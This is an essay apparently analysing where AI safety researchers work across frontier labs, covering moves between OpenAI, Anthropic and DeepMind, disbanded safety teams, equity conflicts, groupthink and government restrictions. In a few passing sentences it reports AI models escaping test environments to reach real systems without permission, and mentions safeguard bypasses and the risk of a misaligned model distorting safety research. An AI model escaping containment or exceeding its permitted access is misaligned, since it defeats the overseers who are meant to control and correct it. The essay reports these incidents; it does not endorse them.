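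The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would matter most at a lab with a tiny safety team. A researcher in a team of a hundred can take a difficult question to a colleague, but in a team of three, the person who knows the answer probably works somewhere else, and the researcher needs to know whether she is allowed to call them.

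## What do researchers' moves between labs show?

If a lab's safety work got worse after a safety researcher left for another lab, or the new lab's got better, that would be fairly direct evidence about where such researchers do the most good. Many have moved since 2020, but journalists have mostly recorded who left and why, and hardly anyone has measured what happened to either team afterwards.

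### How strong is the pull towards Anthropic?

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1, also in Anthropic's favor. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

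These figures cover engineers or employees in general, few of whom work on safety. They come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. The two ratios concern only OpenAI and DeepMind, so they don't show who joins or leaves the labs with the smallest safety teams.

SignalFire doesn't explain whether its ratios compare numbers of people or each person's chance of moving. If they compare numbers, the sizes of the companies affect the ratios. Suppose OpenAI had 1,500 engineers and Anthropic had 500 (invented figures), and each engineer had a 2% chance of moving to the other company in a year. Thirty would move to Anthropic and ten to OpenAI, a ratio of 3 to 1, even though nobody preferred either company. SignalFire accepts that some of the flow was predictable, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

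Newer figures also show people moving to Anthropic, though less dramatically. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the company Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's figure had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026, so it was still hiring more people than it lost.

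Moves between labs in general are a poor guide to where safety researchers go. Nearly as many people left DeepMind for Meta as for Anthropic, yet McAleese counted only five technical safety researchers at Meta. Zeki also leaves out managers, so its figures would miss many heads of safety teams, whose departures get the most attention.

People also join Anthropic for reasons unrelated to safety. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) mentions flexible working, autonomy and Claude's popularity among programmers. Others want shares before a company lists on the stock market. Dario Amodei has worried that some recruits come for the money rather than the mission, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. A researcher's choice of Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence that she expects to do more good there.

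### Anthropic's founders

The most important departure led to the creation of Anthropic. In 2020, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several other researchers. Fortune (2025) reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* reports that Daniela Amodei had led safety and policy at OpenAI, and links the split to Microsoft's involvement in the company from 2019.

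OpenAI lost some of the people who had developed training from human feedback, as well as managers who could argue for safety at the highest level. They started a new company, so no existing safety team gained them.

OpenAI then rebuilt its safety leadership. It hired Jan Leike from DeepMind in 2021 and announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Johannes Heidecke, who joined as a safety analyst in 2021, was running OpenAI's safety systems by 2024. So a lab can apparently replace much of its safety leadership in about three years, although OpenAI did so partly by taking a researcher from DeepMind. That is also a long time for a lab to be short of senior safety staff when its models are improving this fast.

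### Who left when Superalignment ended?

In May 2024, Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned and OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, which had lasted ten months. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint about the company's priorities. The team had also received only about 1% or 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised.

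Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, saying he wanted to "continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). His new team planned to study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check, how to use weak models to train stronger ones, and how to automate alignment research. OpenAI's team had been working on much the same things, so most of the research programme seems to have moved with him. Other labs could still use the results if Anthropic published them, but OpenAI had lost one of the few people senior enough to argue with its managers.

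Many others left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, and that only about 16 remained by August. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Collin Burns, lead author on the Superalignment team's 2023 paper on weak and strong models. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

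SignalFire's retention figure can serve as a rough baseline. If OpenAI keeps 67% of its people for two years and they leave at a steady rate, it should lose about one in eight over eight months. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people, but this group lost 14. The group's size is one former employee's estimate, and SignalFire's figure covers the whole company, but the gap is too wide for ordinary turnover to explain.

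Whether these departures did harm overall depends on where people went and how much more they could do there. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 14 had joined a safety team of 40 at another lab, though in fact they went to various places. If we use the square-root curve from the three-lab model and assume both labs were equally likely to matter, the old team's output would fall from 5.5 units to 4.0, while the new team's would rise from 6.3 to 7.3. The total would fall by about half a unit. To make up for that loss, a team of any given size would have to do at least 44% more good at the new lab than at the old one. Researchers who couldn't get chips at their old lab might well improve by that much.

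Some of the gains didn't last. Schulman went to Anthropic in August 2024 but left the following February for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, also joined Murati's company after leaving in November 2024. In the summer of 2026, Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI. Experienced safety researchers may not stay in safety, so counting where they went in the first few months can overstate the value of a move.

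### Two moves in opposite directions

At the beginning of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each lost a senior safety person to the other within a few weeks.

In January, Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team. Vallone had founded OpenAI's model policy research team and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Vallone had spent the past year on how a model should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental illness. Several families had sued after relatives took their own lives following conversations with chatbots.

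Vallone's work inside OpenAI had high stakes because the company has an enormous number of chatbot users. A successor could use whatever Vallone's team had written down, but would have to learn the difficult cases. Anthropic gained someone with unusual experience of how ordinary people use chatbots, though alignment research might not use all of it. No published evidence shows whether OpenAI's models treated vulnerable users worse after Vallone left.

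In February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes such as biological attacks. Sam Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

People who favour dispersion would like to see more moves like this one. It put an experienced person in charge of important in-house work, and Anthropic still had plenty of safety staff. The post had also been unstable. In 2024, OpenAI moved its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025, and by December OpenAI was advertising for a replacement.

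Scandinaro ran preparedness for only about five months. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and gave responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior people elsewhere in the company. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but confirmed that research leaders for the different risks now reported to its head of safety. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of self-improving AI.

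In early August, OpenAI slowed down its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Scandinaro might have helped prepare for that decision, but The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't said who made it.

### What became of OpenAI's safety teams?

Preparedness was one of several safety teams that OpenAI created and later reorganised.

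| Team | Its job | What happened to it | Its last leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Align systems much smarter than people | OpenAI broke it up in May 2024 | Leike went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded a start-up |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very powerful AI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 | Miles Brundage left to do independent policy work |
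| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then left |
| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks | OpenAI divided up its work in July 2026, but denies disbanding it | Scandinaro took another job at OpenAI |
| Safety Systems | Make models safe to release | It came under a combined research and safety chief in July 2026 | Heidecke left |

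A company can disband a safety team without reducing its safety staff. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that all seven members moved to other teams. Kokotajlo likewise said that some who stayed after Superalignment ended were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. In Olson's broad count of March 2026, OpenAI still had the largest safety staff of the four labs.

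When a lab reorganises often, though, a researcher who has spent a year finding out which manager can delay a release may have to start again with a different manager. Superalignment had a four-year plan but lasted less than a year. A researcher choosing between labs should probably ask how long her prospective team is likely to last, as well as how big it is.

The biggest reorganisation came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. Heidecke announced that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. In a memo that WIRED saw, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the demands on safety were increasing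 because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often.

Chen's reasoning is plausible. A separate safety team's warnings can go unread, while people who work beside the engineers may notice problems earlier and have more chance of fixing them. But a safety specialist inside a product team also reports to someone who has a launch date to meet. And if one person watches for biological risks and another for hacking, perhaps nobody will notice a danger that involves both. OpenAI was in effect deciding whether to gather or spread out its safety staff within one company, and similar arguments apply to spreading researchers across labs.

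Other leaders left the same summer as Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) offers another explanation for the wider run of executive departures, which included the heads of sales and operations. A source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. That could be true of some and not others. Either way, the heads of sales, operations, ethics and safety all left within weeks, so it isn't clear that OpenAI was driving out safety people in particular.

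David Robinson resigned in October, soon after the company dismissed three safety researchers, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's coverage of the resignation reported no connection between the two.

### Leaving the labs altogether

Some safety researchers leave for organisations that don't build frontier models. Brundage left OpenAI because he expected to have more impact in the nonprofit sector, where he could publish freely and be more independent. Steven Adler also left OpenAI, and called the race to build very powerful AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

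Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR is more surprising, because he left the lab with the strongest reputation for safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition makes every frontier lab, including Anthropic, spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do them too much damage. He writes that luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an accident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

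Benton would count it as a success if AI progress continued at today's pace instead of speeding up. He thinks limiting progress is technically feasible, but that the political will is missing and companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust lawsuits. He doubts the political will can develop while the public doesn't know what the labs' most advanced systems can do. A company could lose control of its models without anyone outside knowing. At METR, he hopes to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies have a stronger reason to deal with the risks. He also wants labs to report accidents and near misses, and to let outsiders check whether they follow adequate safety policies.

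If Benton is right about competition, moving a researcher between labs does little about the main problem, because both labs are under the same pressure. By McAleese's 2025 figures, Benton's move from Anthropic to METR would have taken Anthropic's technical safety team from 40 to 39 and METR's staff from 31 to 32. Anthropic has since grown, so it probably lost an even smaller share of its team. METR works with several labs, so one more person there adds a little safety expertise at each of them. This spreads expertise without anyone having to join a careless lab, although METR can examine only the labs that let it in.

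A former employee can give an evaluator knowledge that is hard to get otherwise, such as which internal records to ask for. Confidentiality agreements may stop him from using some of it, and he may still have friends at the company he is supposed to judge and own shares in it. METR should have him examine another company's models first.

Researchers can also warn the public by resigning. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a sharp rise in public attention to AI risk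 in the following days. Coxon's own influence is hard to judge, however, because the chief executives of several AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

Most resignations get far less attention than this, and a researcher can resign from a lab only once. She may not need to resign to warn the public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan. Hubinger gave the same warning while keeping his job and his influence inside the company. Staff at a less tolerant lab might have to choose between speaking publicly and keeping their jobs.

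People also move from outside organisations into the labs. Carlsmith, for example, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character.

### Did either lab change afterwards?

Kokotajlo recalled that 16 safety staff remained at OpenAI in August 2024, after a wave of departures. In 2025, McAleese estimated from public profiles that OpenAI had 15 technical safety researchers. That might mean OpenAI hadn't rebuilt the group a year later, but the two figures were reached differently, so their agreement could easily be a coincidence.

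Anthropic's gain is even harder to determine, because McAleese's survey has no reliable figures for the size of the company's team in earlier years.

In the comparison of the labs' publications, safety became a larger share of OpenAI's published work and a smaller share of Anthropic's. This is the opposite of what we would expect if safety research had followed the researchers. The count was too rough to prove that the moves had no effect, but it doesn't support the idea that OpenAI's safety research left with its researchers.

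Counting safety reports wouldn't settle the question either. OpenAI kept publishing them for its major launches during these years. A lab that has lost its best testers can still publish a report of the usual length, but the report would miss problems those testers would have found, and outsiders might discover them only after an accident.

The lab that gained people doesn't clearly have a better accident record. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and reached real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's accident was more serious, but two accidents are far too few to show how years of staff changes affected safety. A bigger safety team may also discover more of its company's accidents, which would make the company's record look worse.

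### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

People often leave a lab because it is already changing. Suppose a company decides to release models faster. Its safety staff get less time for tests, some resign, and the tests become less thorough. The tests would have got worse even if everyone had stayed, but the departures look like the cause because they come before the worst of the decline.

An essay in Lawfare treated the 2024 departures as a warning. It argued that Leike and the others would have left only if OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety work, because they believed AI might be extremely dangerous and OpenAI was perhaps the best place to do something about it. The argument is stronger for Kokotajlo, who left the labs, than for Leike, who could continue almost the same research at Anthropic. Researchers also leave because they are exhausted, or because a friend is starting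 a company. Still, if the essay is even partly right, anyone comparing OpenAI before and after the departures would blame the departures for damage that managers had already done.

The same difficulty arises at Google DeepMind, which lost more researchers at about the time it made publishing harder, with a tougher internal review and a six-month delay for some commercially sensitive papers. The new rules may have driven people away, and they would also have reduced the number of papers even if nobody had left. Comparing the number of papers before and after the departures would therefore probably exaggerate the harm the departures did.

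Departures can also cause more departures. When Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in late 2024, she mentioned "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture", Futurism reported. If each departure leads, on average, to r more, the eventual total is 1/(1 − r), counting the first. With r at 0.5, a lab loses an average of two people for each one who first decides to leave. Leaving a small team would then do more damage than it seems to, but it also means that the 14 people who left OpenAI didn't make 14 independent judgements about the company.

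Departures can also prompt improvements. Weeks after Leike resigned, OpenAI set up a new safety and security committee, and that August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. OpenAI might have done both anyway, but if embarrassment over the departures played a part, the people who left improved its safety a little.

Measuring how departures affect a lab's safety work requires comparing it with a second lab that was under similar pressure but kept its staff. Suppose the lab that lost people went from ten serious safety tests per model to six, while the second lab went from ten to eight. If the labs would otherwise have changed in the same way, the departures would account for a loss of two tests rather than four. With only about five frontier labs, all recruiting from each other, it is hard to find a second lab that the same moves didn't affect.

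It would help to study people who left for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as illness, a visa problem or a partner's job in another city. Waldinger's study of German universities had this advantage because the departures were forced. Researchers would also have to check whether the old lab hired a replacement, and whom the new lab would have hired otherwise. Only the labs have the most useful measures, such as how many days testers get before a release and how often managers accept advice to delay. Evaluators inside the labs could perhaps collect these figures if the companies agreed.

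DeepMind's employment contracts might make such a study easier. The company reportedly stops some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave, while still paying them. If a safety researcher under such a contract left in January and started at Anthropic in December, any harm to DeepMind should begin almost a year before any benefit to Anthropic. The delay would help separate the two effects from changes that affect the whole industry at once. It is also a drawback of moving, because neither lab gets the researcher's work for up to a year.

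Even a very good study of past moves would provide little evidence about the labs with the fewest safety staff. The best-known moves have been among OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, or out of the labs altogether. No well-known group of experienced safety researchers has moved together to Meta or xAI, so nobody has seen what such a group could do there.

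## What are the dangers of having most safety researchers at one company?

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote at Open Philanthropy about whether advanced AI might destroy humanity, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He published his reasons along with the arguments against going, one of which was that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He thought this could do harm in five ways. People there might come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and working there might carry too much prestige. Some of them would be more useful elsewhere, and the field would be badly exposed if anything went wrong at Anthropic.

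He went because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident. Few jobs involve deciding how a frontier model should behave, and his background in philosophy suited this one. He also wanted to see how a frontier lab works after years of writing about labs from a distance. His response to the concern about concentration was mostly to accept that he would make it slightly worse.

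Carlsmith puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for avoiding this. He still guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm, partly because he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. But he notes that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If many of them would be making OpenAI or Meta more careful, a world without Anthropic looks better than it does at first.

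### Would they all make the same mistake?

Colleagues read the same drafts, eat lunch together and learn which worries their coworkers consider naive. People who strongly disagree with a company tend to leave or never apply, so those who remain agree more and more.

Suppose nine people vote on whether a model is safe to release, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If eight of them instead adopt the opinion of the ninth, a respected colleague, the majority will be right only 70% of the time.

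Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, offers some testimony that this happens at Anthropic. He worked there from October 2024 to the summer of 2026, first researching how to train models to use computers and later leading an infrastructure team. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He writes that he hadn't understood how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he left, because the intelligent, well-meaning people around him shared many of his biases.

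This is one person's experience, and he may have traded one group's assumptions for another's. But if people can't see their shared biases from the inside, asking current employees whether they suffer from groupthink won't reveal much.

Carlsmith expected to be more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, so the company hires people who disagree with its prevailing view. He had published his opinions before he joined, which makes it easier for others to notice if his views change. He planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, but he didn't rule out moving towards his colleagues' views, since they might be right. That is reasonable, but if his views do change, outsiders will struggle to tell whether he has learned something or just conformed to his colleagues.

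Moving researchers to other labs may reduce groupthink less than expected. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, writes that the mixture of fear and greed that paralysed him at Anthropic three years earlier is now everywhere in the San Francisco Bay Area. If so, a researcher who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI could keep the same friends, rumours and assumptions. A job in another city might do more to help her think independently.

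### What do company shares do to a researcher's judgement?

A safety researcher may have to tell managers that a model isn't safe to release. If she owns shares in the company, being right could cost her a lot of money.

A commenter argued that someone in Carlsmith's position should make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and thought it was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He decided to accept his shares anyway, for now, because he could give away a lot of the money and because it would also bring him security, help his family and let him fund his own projects.

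Another Anthropic employee said that their shares hardly affected their judgement, and that they had perhaps never thought about the shares when arguing for measures that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed but thought other pressures were much stronger, including friends, a secure and prestigious job, and the feeling of being an insider. If that is right, paying safety staff in cash rather than shares would solve only a small part of the problem.

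Several employees plan to donate much of their money. According to one of them, Anthropic matches donations of up to half of an early employee's shares three to one, and up to a quarter of a later employee's shares one to one. But giving shares away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose an early employee pledges half of her $10 million in shares. With the match, charities will receive $20 million. If a safety decision then halves the share price, she loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million. A generous person might find the charities' loss harder to accept than her own.

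Anthropic has partly dealt with this at the top of the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company and generally choose a majority of its board. Once the shares trade on a stock exchange, employees who want less money invested in Anthropic should also find it easier to sell.

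Researchers at other labs own shares too, but concentration gives many of the field's researchers a financial interest in the same company. If safety researchers worked at five companies, those with OpenAI shares would have no financial reason to excuse Anthropic's mistakes, and vice versa. They would still share an interest in the AI boom continuing. Carlsmith had that interest before he joined Anthropic, because he already owned shares in other AI-related companies.

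### Who is free to criticise Anthropic?

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could say in public. The company has to approve anything he publishes about his work there, such as his work on the document that describes Claude's character. He can write about other subjects, including AI, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to keep the company's communications staff informally up to date. If he found he couldn't write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

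These terms are generous, but they let Anthropic stop Carlsmith from speaking on one subject, flaws in Claude's character, and that is the subject the public would most want to hear him discuss. He was also a well-known writer who was in a position to turn the job down. A 25-year-old engineer may not think to ask for such terms, or may not get them.

Employee shares and limits on speech are most troubling when a company combines them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after the report. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own exit agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. It said it had never tied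 these promises to shares already earned and wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

Anthropic's staff sometimes criticise the company openly. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned in protest, and several employees signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. But these examples don't show how many others keep their criticisms to themselves.

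People outside Anthropic might also hold back from criticizing it. If most of the good jobs are at one company, an academic who criticizes it may be criticizing her next employer and the work of her friends. I don't know of anyone who has measured this effect, and METR's blunt review of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against it.

 

### Prestige, and talent that other labs need more

A famous team attracts applicants who know little about it beyond its name, and people give its members' opinions extra weight. Other groups then struggle to recruit, even for jobs where a newcomer would do more good. The evidence for this at Anthropic is little more than impressions, such as the employee's remark about feeling like an insider and Vendrov's complaint about "inner ring gossip". Prestige can also be useful, as when Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning about AI, which people probably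 took more seriously because he had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Carlsmith thought the worry about talent concentrating at one company should make safety researchers think hard about nonprofits, governments and other AI companies before choosing Anthropic. He judged that his particular job was notably better there, and he also valued having more colleagues with similar interests. He said that if he left, it would most likely be for more useful work.

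His answer is convincing for an unusual job like his, but much less convincing for someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, because every frontier lab needs people who do that.

### What if the June order had lasted?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor.

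The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return the next day, so the interruption lasted less than three weeks.

A permanent order would have done more harm to safety work. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). Foreign safety researchers could have kept studying older models, but their American colleagues would have had to do all the testing and monitoring of the strongest ones.

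If 40% of the 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic in McAleese's survey were foreign nationals (an invented share), the order would have shut 16 people out of Anthropic's best models, or 18% of the 90 researchers at the four labs. If the 90 had been spread evenly across five labs, the same order against one lab would have shut out about seven.

If every lab were equally likely to receive such an order, spreading researchers out would limit the damage from any one order but wouldn't change the average loss. But Anthropic may be a more likely target than most. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the company warned in its filing that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff. The outspokenness that attracts safety researchers to Anthropic could therefore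 also put their work at risk.

Researchers who lose access at one lab can normally take their expertise to another, but visas could make this harder. The US government approved 219 people for H-1B visas, which are for specialised workers, at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Foreign workers who lose their jobs can currently stay in the country for 60 days, but the Trump administration has proposed ending this grace period. Without it, some researchers might have to leave the United States before they could find another lab.

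Spreading safety researchers across labs would not have protected their work if the government had applied the same rule to every lab. Albergotti argued that such a rule would make frontier models unprofitable to develop, and perhaps even illegal, because foreigners work on them at all the major labs. Fortune (2026) reported a suggestion that some safety-minded people, perhaps including Anthropic's own staff, might welcome the order because it could slow AI down. An industry-wide ban might have reduced both the danger and the number of people studying it, while a ban on Anthropic alone would have slowed only that lab.

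### What does the Pentagon dispute mean for safety work?

The earlier dispute has lasted much longer. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

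Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. A long fall in sales could eventually leave less money for safety research, but there is little sign of this yet. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has $131 billion on hand.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could matter more for which models the government uses. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks failed, according to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. If the armed forces come to rely on OpenAI's models, safety researchers at Anthropic will have no way to inspect those models or object to how the military uses them. Anthropic may have been right to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the refusal suggests it will give up money for a principle. But if most safety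 researchers work for a company the government won't buy from, few will be close to some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

### Could the failure come from inside?

Anthropic could also change direction without any pressure from the government. After the share sale, its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The trust will choose most of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. So if a few people changed their minds, or lost their colleagues' confidence, the effects would reach a large part of the field. The employees' votes offer some protection, as long as enough employees still care about safety.

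Claude is another shared weakness. Anthropic says in its filing that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work". If dozens of researchers use the same model to write and run their experiments, one hidden flaw in it could distort many of their results in the same way. Researchers at a lab with a different model would be more likely to notice the problem.

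### Does safety talent keep Anthropic racing?

Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. His letter starts from the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. Anyone who believes this has an unselfish reason to keep the company ahead, and can more easily justify relaxing a safety rule that might make it fall behind. The belief also depends on thinking badly of the other labs. If OpenAI turned out to be reasonably trustworthy, Anthropic would find it harder to justify moving so fast.

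Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first, the company wasn't sure it should work on making models more capable. Later, it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. In June, Anthropic said it was keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, at some cost to its business, so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. Zarkesh says the company later retreated from this policy, and he lists it among the safety measures that gave way to competition.

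Some of the distrust he describes is documented. Goldman quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater". It isn't clear from the memo whether this was an accurate judgement of a rival or a convenient one.

The belief that one lab is safer than its rivals could become self-fulfilling if safety researchers gather there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic and a rival are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful AI, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic does and 20% if the rival does. The overall risk is 15%. Ten safety researchers then leave the rival for Anthropic, which cuts Anthropic's risk to 9.5% and raises the rival's to 23%. The overall risk rises to about 16%, but Anthropic now has a better argument for staying ahead because the gap in risk between the two labs has grown. To bring the overall risk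 back to 15%, the move would also have to raise Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to about 59%.

Anthropic argues that a leading lab, unlike an outsider, can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models and publish what it finds, and that politicians are more likely to listen to it. Zarkesh accepts that a strong competitive position is valuable, and he gives Anthropic credit for admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next model and moving researchers to safety work. Those decisions suggest that the company cares about more than winning.

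A lead is most useful if the company eventually uses it for safety work. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic plans to do this by racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing for alignment research. But CA23 also argues that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. If that is right, staying ahead would leave very little time for that research. Carlsmith was also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a large cost to its business.

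Zarkesh proposes more trust between labs rather than a different distribution of researchers. He regards OpenAI's decision to publish its models' pretraining losses, which are normally among a lab's most closely guarded figures, as an act of good faith. But he admits that OpenAI may prefer a limit based on those figures out of self-interest. Such a limit, like an agreement to keep models' reasoning readable, would be easier to agree on if both companies had experienced safety people.

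### How could one good lab help everyone?

The best argument for concentration is that one lab with good safety practices can show what is possible. When a company claims that monitoring all of its AI agents is impossible, a regulator has trouble proving it wrong. If another lab already monitors all of its agents and still makes money, the regulator can ask how much that costs and require everyone to do the same.

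Something like this happened with cars after the US Congress ordered manufacturers in 1970 to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within a few years. American carmakers said they couldn't do it in time, but Honda developed an engine that met the 1975 standard. The American carmakers still won a year's delay, but Honda's engine made their claim much harder to believe.

A thinly spread field might never show what a thorough safety programme looks like from the start of training to release. Five teams of 18 could each have only a reasonable monitor and a few good tests. Anthropic has set some precedents, including the first frontier safety framework and the promise to admit outside evaluators. CA23 is highly critical of the company's strategy but still thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

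The same influence can spread a weak standard. In the autumn of 2026, a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. Mowshowitz didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything it wanted. A company with a large safety staff may still not ask for strong laws, because its lobbyists also have a business to protect.

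The argument also requires only that one lab have enough researchers to do the job well, which may be far fewer than most of the field. Once Anthropic can show that a monitor works, hiring another researcher adds little to the demonstration, but other labs will still need their own experts to copy the monitor.
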